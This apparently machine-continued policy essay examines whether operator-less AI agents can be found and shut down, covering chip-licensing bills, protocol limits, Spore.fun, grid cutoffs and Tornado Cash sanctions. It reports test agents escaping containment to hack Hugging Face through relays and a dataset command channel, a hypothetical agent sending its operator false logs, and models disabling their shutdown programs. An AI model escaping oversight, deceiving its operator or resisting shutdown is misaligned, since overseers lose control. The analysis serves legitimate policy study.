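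In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in American data centres. The mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections, but Rehman objects that these would give smugglers time to move incriminating equipment if they knew when inspectors were coming.

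One of the bill's co-sponsors, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, wants to go further. He originally told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules that would stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation the following year requiring a licence to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. That would be much closer to Petrie's proposal.

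The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called even the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia later said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Nvidia's own location tracking, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This makes it hard to accept that tracking is infeasible, but it is not evidence that a secure off-switch is feasible.

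Accounts of the bill's progress differ. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it, while Newsroom America said two days later that its inclusion was still under consideration. Congress had not settled the matter by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser as estimating up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

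### Agents that expire

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has suggested building a cap into the agent itself, either on its lifetime or on the number of actions it can take. This would suit agents whose owners have died or forgotten about them. It would also work on any computer, unlike a licence for a special chip.

A cap on actions restrains fast agents, while a cap on lifetime restrains slow ones. An agent limited to 1,000 actions would finish in under 17 minutes if it took one a second, but could last for 100 days if it took ten a day. A 30-day lifetime would stop the slow agent sooner, but would allow the fast one almost 2.6 million actions. A developer who wanted to restrain both would need to set both caps.

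If the invoice agent created 200 copies and each received a fresh allowance of 1,000 actions, the copies could take 200,000 actions in total. To prevent this, copies would have to share their parent's remaining allowance and expire no later than the parent, and a system outside the agents would have to count their actions.

The main weakness is that an operator who controls the harness can delete or reset the cap. An honest developer could use expiry to guard against accidents, but a criminal would remove it. Outside enforcement would be harder to evade, for example if businesses turned away any agent whose identifier had expired.

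### Hu and Rong's case for protocols

Hu and Rong would put such limits in the protocols that agents use, which are the shared technical rules programs must follow to interact. They draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that architecture regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. For example, a barrier down the middle of a road keeps cars apart even if the drivers don't know the traffic laws. Hu and Rong argue that a protocol can similarly constrain an agent when no operator can be identified or when the operator cannot control it.

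They also use the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern behavior and may carry penalties for disobedience, while constitutive rules define what counts as an action in the first place, as the rules of chess define a legal move. If a computing market accepts only requests with a verifiable identifier, an agent without one cannot rent a machine there, so nobody has to catch or fine it. The market could throttle agents in the same way by rejecting requests above a fixed amount of computing.

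Hu and Rong discuss two draft standards for Ethereum, a large blockchain. ERC-8004 would create registries of agents' identities, reputations and validated work. ERC-8183 would hold payment for a job until an evaluator attests to the work. An optional rule could block funding for an agent whose reputation was too low. Neither standard was mature or in wide use when they wrote in May 2026.

If the invoice agent's customers paid through ERC-8183, an honest evaluator would refuse to attest to work the agent had not done, and the agent would not get the money. That would help protect against fraud. Hu and Rong present the standard as a response to the incapacitation gap, but it doesn't close that gap, because the agent would keep running and could invoice people who paid another way.

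### Legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination

A protocol that can block an agent also gives power to its designers. Hu and Rong set four conditions for using this power.

One problem with limits built into chips and protocols is legitimacy. A building code that requires fire exits has authority because a public institution adopted it, but decentralised AI may have no such institution behind its rules. A vote among token holders could provide some authority, but wealthy holders may dominate it, few others may take part, and people affected by the agents may have no tokens. Chip licensing has an advantage here because a legislature could authorise it.

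Contestability requires a way to challenge and change the rules. This is difficult on a blockchain whose software nobody can alter, so Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures or expiry clauses for rules. A company wrongly refused a 24-hour chip licence could also lose the use of its chips before a court heard the case, so it would need a very fast appeal or a temporary licence until the hearing.

Transparency requires publishing both the code and a readable account of what the protocol restricts, why, and what trade-offs its designers made. For chip licensing, this would mean publishing both the circuit design and the grounds for refusing a licence.

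Non-domination means nobody should be able to use the system to exercise arbitrary power over others. This is probably the hardest condition for chip licensing to meet, because whoever holds the signing key could threaten to stop a critic's or rival's computers. Requiring several signatures reduces this danger only if the signers are independent.

### Adopting the limit and copying software without it

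A protocol works only if people adopt it. Legislators still have to compel chipmakers to include a licence check, or blockchain developers have to persuade others to run the new software. This is a problem for Hu and Rong, because their approach depends on instructions to the people who build the chips and protocols, just as the built-in duties they criticise depend on instructions to people.

Limits built into chips and protocols depend on the people who design and make them. Proponents of such limits accept this, but argue that authorities can find those people even when they cannot find an agent's operator. This is convincing for advanced chips, because a handful of companies dominate their design and manufacture. It is less convincing for software, because anyone can copy publicly available blockchain code, so an anonymous programmer can remove a limit and start a rival network.

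Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents may move to more permissive blockchains. They consider this easier to deal with than an anonymous operator because regulators can focus on a smaller group of builders. Moving is also commercially difficult because copying a network's software does not bring over its users or money. If customers insist on a protocol with limits, an agent on a rival network may struggle to find work.

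That pressure depends on customers checking. The invoice agent's victims may pay by bank transfer without knowing they are dealing with an agent, and then it loses nothing by ignoring the protocol.

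## Whether a running system can be found and cut off in time

Chip licences and protocol rules will miss some agents, and stopping one of those requires shutting down the particular machine it runs on. People disagree about whether anyone could do that in time. On one view, every AI system runs on hardware that someone can unplug. Dean Ball made this point in Hyperdimensional about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

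Most doubters accept that an AI system can be unplugged, but think nobody will know which machines to unplug. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI systems run across many data centres around the world, with backups to protect their work during an outage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point lists laptops, phones and office networks among the places where AI runs, and says "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Her point applies to AI in general, but a court usually wants to stop one agent, which may run on one machine. Ball himself expects unplugging to fail once agents spread across several cloud companies.

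The disagreement is therefore largely about time. Suppose an agent begins to do harm and to move elsewhere at the same moment. The authorities need D hours to notice the harm, L hours to locate the machine, and S hours to obtain an order and carry it out. The agent needs M hours to set itself up on another machine. The order catches the agent only if:

D + L + S < M

If the agent cannot move, a late order still works, but the agent does more damage in the meantime. If it can move, the time it needs to do so, M, may be very short. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under two minutes. A trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter would take more than two hours to copy over the same connection, and would need a group of expensive accelerators to run. Finding and renting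 the new machines could easily take longer than the copying.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, provides real figures for noticing and finding an agent. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards but had controls meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through the shared store that supplied their software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. They broke in using both login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and flaws in the company's own systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

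| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw in the store |
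| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that they were probably behind the intrusion |
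| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model that it had missed |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in fairly quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to earlier that week, after the agents had spent a weekend moving through its clusters. The company's detection system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts, connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

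noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face stopped them by working only on its own systems, where it closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a hosted model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight one. An official issuing a shutdown order that day would not have known whether any model company could carry it out.

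Tracing the agents through their traffic would have been slow and misleading. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines but sent their instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. A program on the compromised machines checked this dataset every five seconds and carried out any new commands. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a relay. An investigator might therefore have traced the attack first to Hugging Face itself or to Modal's customer. An order to disconnect that customer would have removed one relay but left the agents running.

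OpenAI identified its agents by matching credentials. While investigating the alert of 19 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's name for its software store and the same outside account. OpenAI made the identification nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended.

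Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, but it then found another saved version handling a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. A court trying to shut down copies on other people's machines should expect to miss some, since OpenAI overlooked a model running on its own.

The agents had also left behind a signing key and forging code. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found both and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. A shutdown order that ends only the running program may leave its successor with everything it needs to continue, so the order should also require someone to cancel credentials and remove stored tools.

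Most of what the public knows about the delay comes from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore covers the attack but not the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise it. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

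### Why an agent without an operator would be harder to find

OpenAI had monitoring tools on the machines where the agents ran, staff to investigate the alerts, and records to compare with Hugging Face's. Each company held part of the evidence. If the operator were anonymous, the victim would have only its own part, because nobody would come forward with the rest. There might be no second investigation at all if the agent had no operator, unless a cloud company happened to notice something.

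These agents also made no attempt to survive. Ball notes that they did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power. A nine-day search would have had no chance of catching an agent that could move in an hour.

Acting before the search is complete is dangerous. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) predicts that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a Chinese model. A government that guessed wrongly could have shut down an innocent company or accused another state.

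### Cutting the electricity

Even if investigators find the building, they may struggle to turn the system off from outside. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines whether American authorities could do it by cutting the electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully, and it places this measure last among six because it is the most costly and least precise.

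| Measure | Who would act | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
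| Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Compulsory network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges and data-centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

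The first three measures weaken most when the system's operator can't be identified, especially if the model is open-weight. The data-centre operator is therefore often the first party with real power over the machine.

Colgan and colleagues mainly consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, rather than a threat to civilisation, in which officials might disregard the law. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations, using rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows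 nothing wrong.

This agent does have an operator, which is being deceived. If the operator were anonymous, the data centre could stop the machines almost as easily, but they would be harder to find. In the scenario, investigators can trace the rented hardware through the firm's verified billing account. If the customer had paid with cryptocurrency under a false name, investigators would have to start from the agent's traffic, which may pass through relays as it did in July.

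Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. A running model is harder to locate than one being trained. Running a model takes far less computing power, so more sites are suitable, and they are smaller and less conspicuous.

In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. If a site had enough fuel for 48 hours, an order to the electricity company to cut the supply would leave the agent running for two days, or longer if the site received more fuel. By comparison, the OpenAI agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrative access across Hugging Face's clusters.

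For these reasons Colgan and colleagues consider cutting grid power a weak fallback. They think the realistic way to get a shutdown, if private companies will not act voluntarily, is through the courts. A court can order the data-centre operator to stop the machines, which the operator can do whether the power comes from the grid or from a generator. The operator can also leave other customers' machines running, whereas a successful power cut would stop every machine in the building. But a court order takes time, and a judge would need to know which building to name, and possibly which machines.

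The white paper also warns against assuming that the other measures will fail independently. Four things could go wrong: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the agent may have taken over the monitoring, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If each happened independently in one emergency out of ten, all four would coincide in only one out of 10,000. But a capable system could cause them all together by deceiving the people responsible and falsifying what they see. This is a reason to have some controls that the system cannot reach, such as a data-centre technician who can disconnect a machine by hand.

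Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting an agent down probably won't work if it can establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That criticism is slightly overstated for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require covered companies to maintain the means of stopping their models, but the bill has no equivalent requirement for a copy that a stranger runs in a rented data centre.

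### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez's incident study roughly indicates how often technology is the obstacle. Technology was missing in 126 (20%) of the cases where a stop was possible but absent, but in 86% of those involving agentic systems.

Such a large reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 35 agentic cases were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the technical share would run from about 71% to 94%, but the incident database contains only what people noticed and reported.

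The kind of harm is a more serious complication. Perez found that the missing element was mostly technical for physical harms, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, societal and economic harms, such as a fraudulent invoice. Most of the 30 agentic cases involved vehicles or robots, which are likely to do physical harm, so the reversal may reflect those machines more than software agents.

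Perez fixed the coding protocol in advance, which kept him from adjusting the categories to suit the results. But the coding also has limits, because the language models that did it had to judge from written accounts what could have stopped a system, and two such models can easily make the same mistake. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) reports experiments in which some models altered or disabled the program that would have shut them down, which is another reason to take the technical obstacle seriously.

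The study does not separate incidents with no identifiable operator from the rest, so it cannot show how often systems kept running because no operator could be identified, or whether finding the operator would have been enough to stop them.

### Measures against copies all over the world

A court order to one data centre would do little about a system with copies in dozens of countries. In a paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer takes a preliminary look at three technical strategies for dealing with such a system: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised "tool AI". The first two could be used without finding an operator or a particular machine, but they would affect an enormous number of other people.

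A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power networks over a wide area. Each explosion affects only one part of the world, so a government would need several to attack a global system. The pulses would hit hospitals and water supplies along with the AI, and some shielded computers might survive. A government is very unlikely to accept this unless it believes the alternative is worse than a nuclear attack on its own infrastructure.

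Shutting down the internet would isolate the copies from each other and from the victims and businesses they deal with. It would not stop a copy already running on a machine with power. When the connection returned, the surviving copies could resume, so this would be closer to throttling than to a shutdown. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, uses a global internet shutdown as an example of something nearly impossible.

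A tool AI is a system made for a limited job, which here might be finding and disabling the rogue copies. It is the only one of the three that could leave everyone else's computers alone. But it still has to find the copies, and it may have to break into machines without their owners' consent. Its makers would also need to be sure they could stop it afterwards.

These measures are appropriate only in a catastrophe. If an agent were sending false invoices, a government would plainly be wrong to turn off the internet, even if it had no other way to stop it.

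### Defence at the target

A target can often protect itself without finding the attacker. Hugging Face needed neither a court order nor the attacker's address. Rebholz recommends that companies protect themselves this way, using familiar methods such as attack detection to control their own agents and keep outside agents out. He thinks these methods still work, though attacks will come faster.

Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests sending agents' requests through a gateway that can look for odd behaviour, such as a sudden jump in requests, an unusually large data transfer or repeated refusals of permission. He also recommends credentials that expire. The agents in the July attack began with credentials that users had left exposed. If those had lasted only an hour, they would probably have been useless by the time the agents found them. Expiry would have done less to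 stop the agents once they were inside, where they could collect fresh credentials.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Other victims would face the same difficulty, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

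This complicates the case for restricting open-weight models. Nobody could cut off Hugging Face's access to GLM-5.2 during an emergency, for the same reason that nobody can cut off a criminal's access to such a model. It is less clear whether smaller companies could use a model this way. Hugging Face specialises in AI and already had a detection system that used language models, while a dental practice may have neither the computers nor anyone to read the results.

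Whether potential victims can protect themselves also depends on the harm. Customers of the freelance agent can avoid its fraud by checking that they have received the work before they pay, even if they do not know that an agent sent the invoice. But if an agent has already stolen medical records and threatens to publish them, improving the hospital's security will not prevent that. Somebody still has to find the agent, or at least the places where it could publish the records.

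### Planning for a stop that fails

Perez would prepare for this outcome with what he calls adaptation, or safeguards for when an attempt to stop a system fails. He argues that failure should be expected as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, and he recommends redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For example, a hospital that schedules operations with an AI system could keep a manual method and practise using it. If an agent then corrupted the schedule and nobody could find the agent for nine days, the hospital could disconnect the scheduling system and continue treating patients.

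The same preparation makes an order easier to justify. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that suddenly losing a model could disrupt companies' work overnight, which gives officials a reason to hesitate. Suppose an agent would do $10 million of harm if it is dangerous, and cutting off the machines it uses would cost other people $5 million. On average, stopping it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 50%. If those people have fallbacks that reduce their losses to $500,000, the threshold drops to 5%, and officials can act much earlier in the investigation.

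## Whether a system can outlast the loss of its suppliers

An early order still fails if the agent can replace the supplier that obeys it. Hu and Rong think this is increasingly likely because decentralised alternatives exist and are getting cheaper. An agent on an ordinary cloud can wait to move to one until the authorities apply pressure. They add that cutting off funds loses its force against an agent that pays its own costs.

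The opposing view is that decentralised systems still have suppliers, and that putting pressure on those suppliers works, though slowly and incompletely. There is some evidence on both sides. The agents in the Spore.fun experiment paid for their own computing, so it is possible to check who could have stopped them. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer rather than an AI system, but researchers have measured what happened to it when its intermediaries came under pressure.

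### Decentralised computing markets

An agent needs computing power more than any other supply. On a decentralised market such as Akash or io.net, the owner of a machine offers spare capacity, a buyer pays in cryptocurrency, and software matches the two without a contract. The owner automatically receives tokens after proving that the machine did the work. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a case study of Spore.fun, describes sellers ranging from data-centre operators to people with equipment at home.

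Even when the host is anonymous, somebody maintains the matching software for these markets and usually runs a website for it. Sellers also want to exchange their tokens for ordinary money, so a cryptocurrency exchange that refused the tokens would make selling less attractive. Pressure on maintainers and exchanges would not stop a program that is already running, but it would shrink the supply of machines. That matters more for an agent that needs expensive processors than for one that can run on a desktop computer.

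Training is also starting to spread across strangers' computers. Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that volunteers around the world helped to train. No single participant can halt such a training run, a difficulty one researcher calls the "No-Off Problem". Once training ends, each copy of the model still needs a host, as any other model does.

### What ran where in Spore.fun

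Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a decentralised computing network, launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as an experiment in evolution. Each agent combined a language model with Eliza, an open-source agent program. It ran in trusted execution environments on Phala's network and held the keys to its own wallet and X account.

Each agent earned money by issuing its own memecoin rather than by working for customers. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on attention, so the agent promoted its coin on X. Speculators bought the coin, and the agent paid its computing bills from the proceeds. When the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent's software created offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that did not reach this target within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

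There were five generations of agents: the original, its two children (Adam and Eve), six in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, after less than five months, only the original of these 14 agents was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000. Hu and Rong wrote about Spore.fun in the present tense in May 2026, but they cited the 2025 case study, so this does not establish that the agent lasted another year.

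The agents needed plenty of human help, despite the project's motto that only AI may create AI. Trading bots watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought each new coin as soon as it appeared, which wiped out an early generation. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice. People who held a parent's coin also voted on the character and purpose of its children, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). All the money came from speculators, who could lose interest at any time.

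### Who could have ended the Spore.fun agents

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong state that even the person who deploys such an agent cannot unilaterally terminate it. But their own case study mentions a "kill switch" with which the developers could terminate any agent at will. The case study is the better evidence, because Hu and Rong interviewed two of the core developers and followed the agents for four months.

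Several other companies and groups could have acted even without the kill switch:

| Who | Possible measure | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phala and the owners of machines on its network | End the sealed programs and refuse new ones | Stops the agents, unless they can restart on another network |
| The people who maintain the Solana blockchain, where the coins traded | Refuse the agents' transactions | Freezes their money if nearly everyone refuses |
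| Platforms that launched or traded the coins | Remove the coins | Cuts off new income; the programs keep running |
| X | Suspend or slow the accounts | Cuts off publicity, and income with it |
| A model company | None, since the model ran on Phala's network | None |

Phala was the obvious recipient for an order because it describes the machines as its own servers and its team had also built the experiment. One order could therefore have reached both the host and the developers. Sealed hardware would not have prevented a shutdown, because a host can end a sealed program without reading it. If the machines had belonged to many anonymous owners, each able to take over from the others, a court would have found an order much harder to enforce.

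Removing the coins from trading would have stopped the surviving agent slowly, if at all. If the agent rented one processor at $2 an hour, or $1,440 for a 30-day month, its $114,000 would have lasted more than six years without further income. But if much of that wealth was in its own coin, losing the market for the coin would have made that part worthless.

X's limit of 2,400 posts a day per account was too high to slow the original agent, which published 17,232 posts between January and April 2025, or about 144 a day. Other rules gave X more power. Accounts that use its developer tools need a verified phone number, and since April 2025 X has been able to suspend or throttle accounts it considers inauthentic.

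Sealing an agent's hardware also does not protect it from what it reads. Some users repeated an insult so often that it entered an agent's memory, and the agent began to repeat it. Influencing an agent through what it reads would be an unreliable way to enforce an order, but the example weakens the claim that outsiders cannot affect a sealed agent.

Hu and Rong acknowledged in 2025 that an agent's independence remains "provisional" while it relies on companies such as X. Spore.fun is evidence that agents can hold money, pay for computing and reproduce without a person approving each step, but people still had several ways to stop its agents. Nobody has reported a serious attempt to stop them, so it is unclear how they would have coped.

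### Why developers give up the override

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, found a reason why some developers do not want a kill switch even when they can keep one. They interviewed 13 people with experience deploying decentralised agents and analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from an Ethereum conference on agents.

The main motive for giving an agent sole control of the keys was trust. People who deposit money with an agent worry that its developer will steal it, which the developer cannot do without the keys. One interviewee said that investors trusted such agents because no human could suddenly sell off their holdings. Another argued that only a trusted execution environment could assure depositors that nobody had hijacked the agent.

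Requiring these developers to keep an override would therefore remove part of what they are selling. Investors who fear theft will see a shutdown key as something a thief could use. A design that lets someone stop the agent but not take its money would address some of this concern, though investors may still dislike having money stuck in a stopped agent.

The interviewees did not agree on what a decentralised agent is. One said that the agents were not really decentralised, because the models were not on a blockchain and the agents acted on centralised platforms. A developer who had built an agent that ran entirely in sealed hardware said that he could not access its email or social-media account. But he also described keys for controlling updates and execution. One person, a group or the members of an organisation voting on a blockchain could hold these keys. A court would want to know who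 held them before it accepted that nobody could stop the agent.

The sample is small and better suited to studying motives than control. Hu and colleagues recruited known developers and people those developers recommended, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. Interviewees may also misjudge how independent their agents are, or have a commercial reason to exaggerate it.

### Four barriers to an agent that supports itself

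An agent that speculators no longer fund has to earn its living. Qu and colleagues express the requirement as a comparison of expected revenue, E[R], with the cost of operating:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Retries are the cost of redoing work that failed. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting one processor full time for that week would cost $336 at the assumed price of $2 an hour, which is more than the agent earned. It could still have covered its costs by using a cheaper machine or running for only part of the day.

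They identify four barriers to doing this for long:

- Benchmarks suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on some tasks, but most tests involve one isolated task, not continuous work across several services.
- Online platforms try to exclude automated accounts, using identity checks, puzzles meant for humans and outright bans.
- Attackers can plant instructions in what an agent reads and trick it into sending them its money.
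- Prices, rules and available work change, and an agent that rewrites its own methods may make itself worse.

These judgements date from early 2026, and better models will probably weaken the first and last barriers. But platforms can improve their defences as agents improve, and a law could require them to. These defences are also the most useful barrier for enforcement, because banning an account cuts the agent's revenue and raises its costs, since it has to open another account and redo the work.

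For an agent that can copy itself, Qu and colleagues add a race. Its line survives if it creates new copies faster than others remove them. Suppose the agent that sends false invoices has 200 copies, that each creates a new one every ten days on average, and that the authorities remove 20% of the copies a day. The number then shrinks at a net rate of about 10% a day:

N(t) = 200 × e^((0.1 − 0.2)t)

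On average, the number of copies halves every week and falls to one after about 53 days. If the authorities remove only 5% a day, the number doubles every two weeks. They can therefore remove the copies gradually, as long as they keep going.

Payments may also be traceable to a person. Qu and colleagues describe systems in which every copy shares a wallet with the developer or pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect these to appear earlier than fully independent copies because developers want to profit. If the authorities identify a developer who shares a wallet with the copies, that developer can withdraw the funds to slow them down. Even an anonymous developer has to collect the profits somewhere, and investigators can try to trace those payments.

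### How Tornado Cash worked, and what the sanctions did

Tornado Cash hides the path of a cryptocurrency payment. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as one ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), in a shared pool, along with a code derived from a secret. To withdraw the money to a new address, the user later proves that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. An outsider guessing who made the withdrawal has a one in 1,000 chance of being right if 1,000 people have made deposits, but a one in 100 chance if only 100 have. When people leave, the service therefore hides everyone who remains less well.

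Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, runs as a set of smart contracts that its developers made unalterable in 2020. On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from dealing with it, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. A court later sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the founders, to more than five years in prison. Neither measure changed the code, which went on accepting deposits and paying withdrawals.

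But far fewer people used it. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly activity on Ethereum from January 2020 until the sanctions with activity from then until December 2023:

| Weekly average | Before | After | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
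| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

These figures would not have fallen to zero even if everyone bound by the sanctions had obeyed them, because the sanctions applied mainly to Americans. Brownworth and colleagues could not tell which users were American.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a steeper fall, with activity dropping by more than 90% within a month on each of the three blockchains they covered until June 2025. Their pre-sanctions average is probably too high, at least for Ethereum, where they put it at more than 3,800 deposits a week. At that rate, the service would have taken only 53 weeks to reach the roughly 202,000 Ethereum deposits they count in its whole history. The New York Fed's average fits that total much better, so a fall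 of about three-quarters is the safer figure for Ethereum.

The two teams also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ETH and lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before, and they consider the service still viable. The first team's own counts favour the second. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits and multiplying by the size of each pool's deposits leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025:

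(4,139 × 0.1) + (2,944 × 1) + (1,531 × 10) + (1,294 × 100) ≈ 148,000

That is about a quarter below 200,000, not two-thirds. People used Tornado Cash much less often but left a lot of money in it.

Some of the remaining users moved large sums. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that 487 addresses deposited 47,057 ETH in the first eight weeks or so, then worth about $63 million, or roughly $129,000 per address. Honest users who wanted privacy had good reason to leave to avoid breaking the law, which thieves had already done. The sanctions may therefore have reduced criminal use by less than total use, though transaction counts alone can't show whether they did.

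### Which intermediaries complied

Authorities could not shut down the contracts, but most people used them through third-party software. The main websites went offline. Wallet makers disabled access or displayed warnings, some exchanges blocked payments connected with the service, and companies that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to carry those involving it. People could still use the contracts directly, but that takes more technical skill.

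Cristodaro and colleagues found similar falls on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, two blockchains with weaker ties to American companies. They suggest that wallet makers reused the same compliance software on every chain. If so, pressure from one country can spread through shared tools and is harder to escape by changing networks than Hu and Rong imply.

Compliance was weaker among the people who run Ethereum itself. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks. Specialised builders assemble most blocks, validators choose which to add, and about 7,500 computers keep copies of the result. After a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023 (an appeals court later reversed the decision), builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. The two largest validators kept accepting blocks that contained them, and none of the computers rejected those blocks.

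A transaction needs only one willing builder. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so even if 89% of blocks are closed to a transaction, it waits only nine blocks on average, or slightly under two minutes. Tornado Cash therefore depended on the last few builders willing to include its transactions. By late 2023, Titan Builder, which had built 10.6% of blocks, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through large builders. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship was fragile, since one more refusal could have caused much longer delays.

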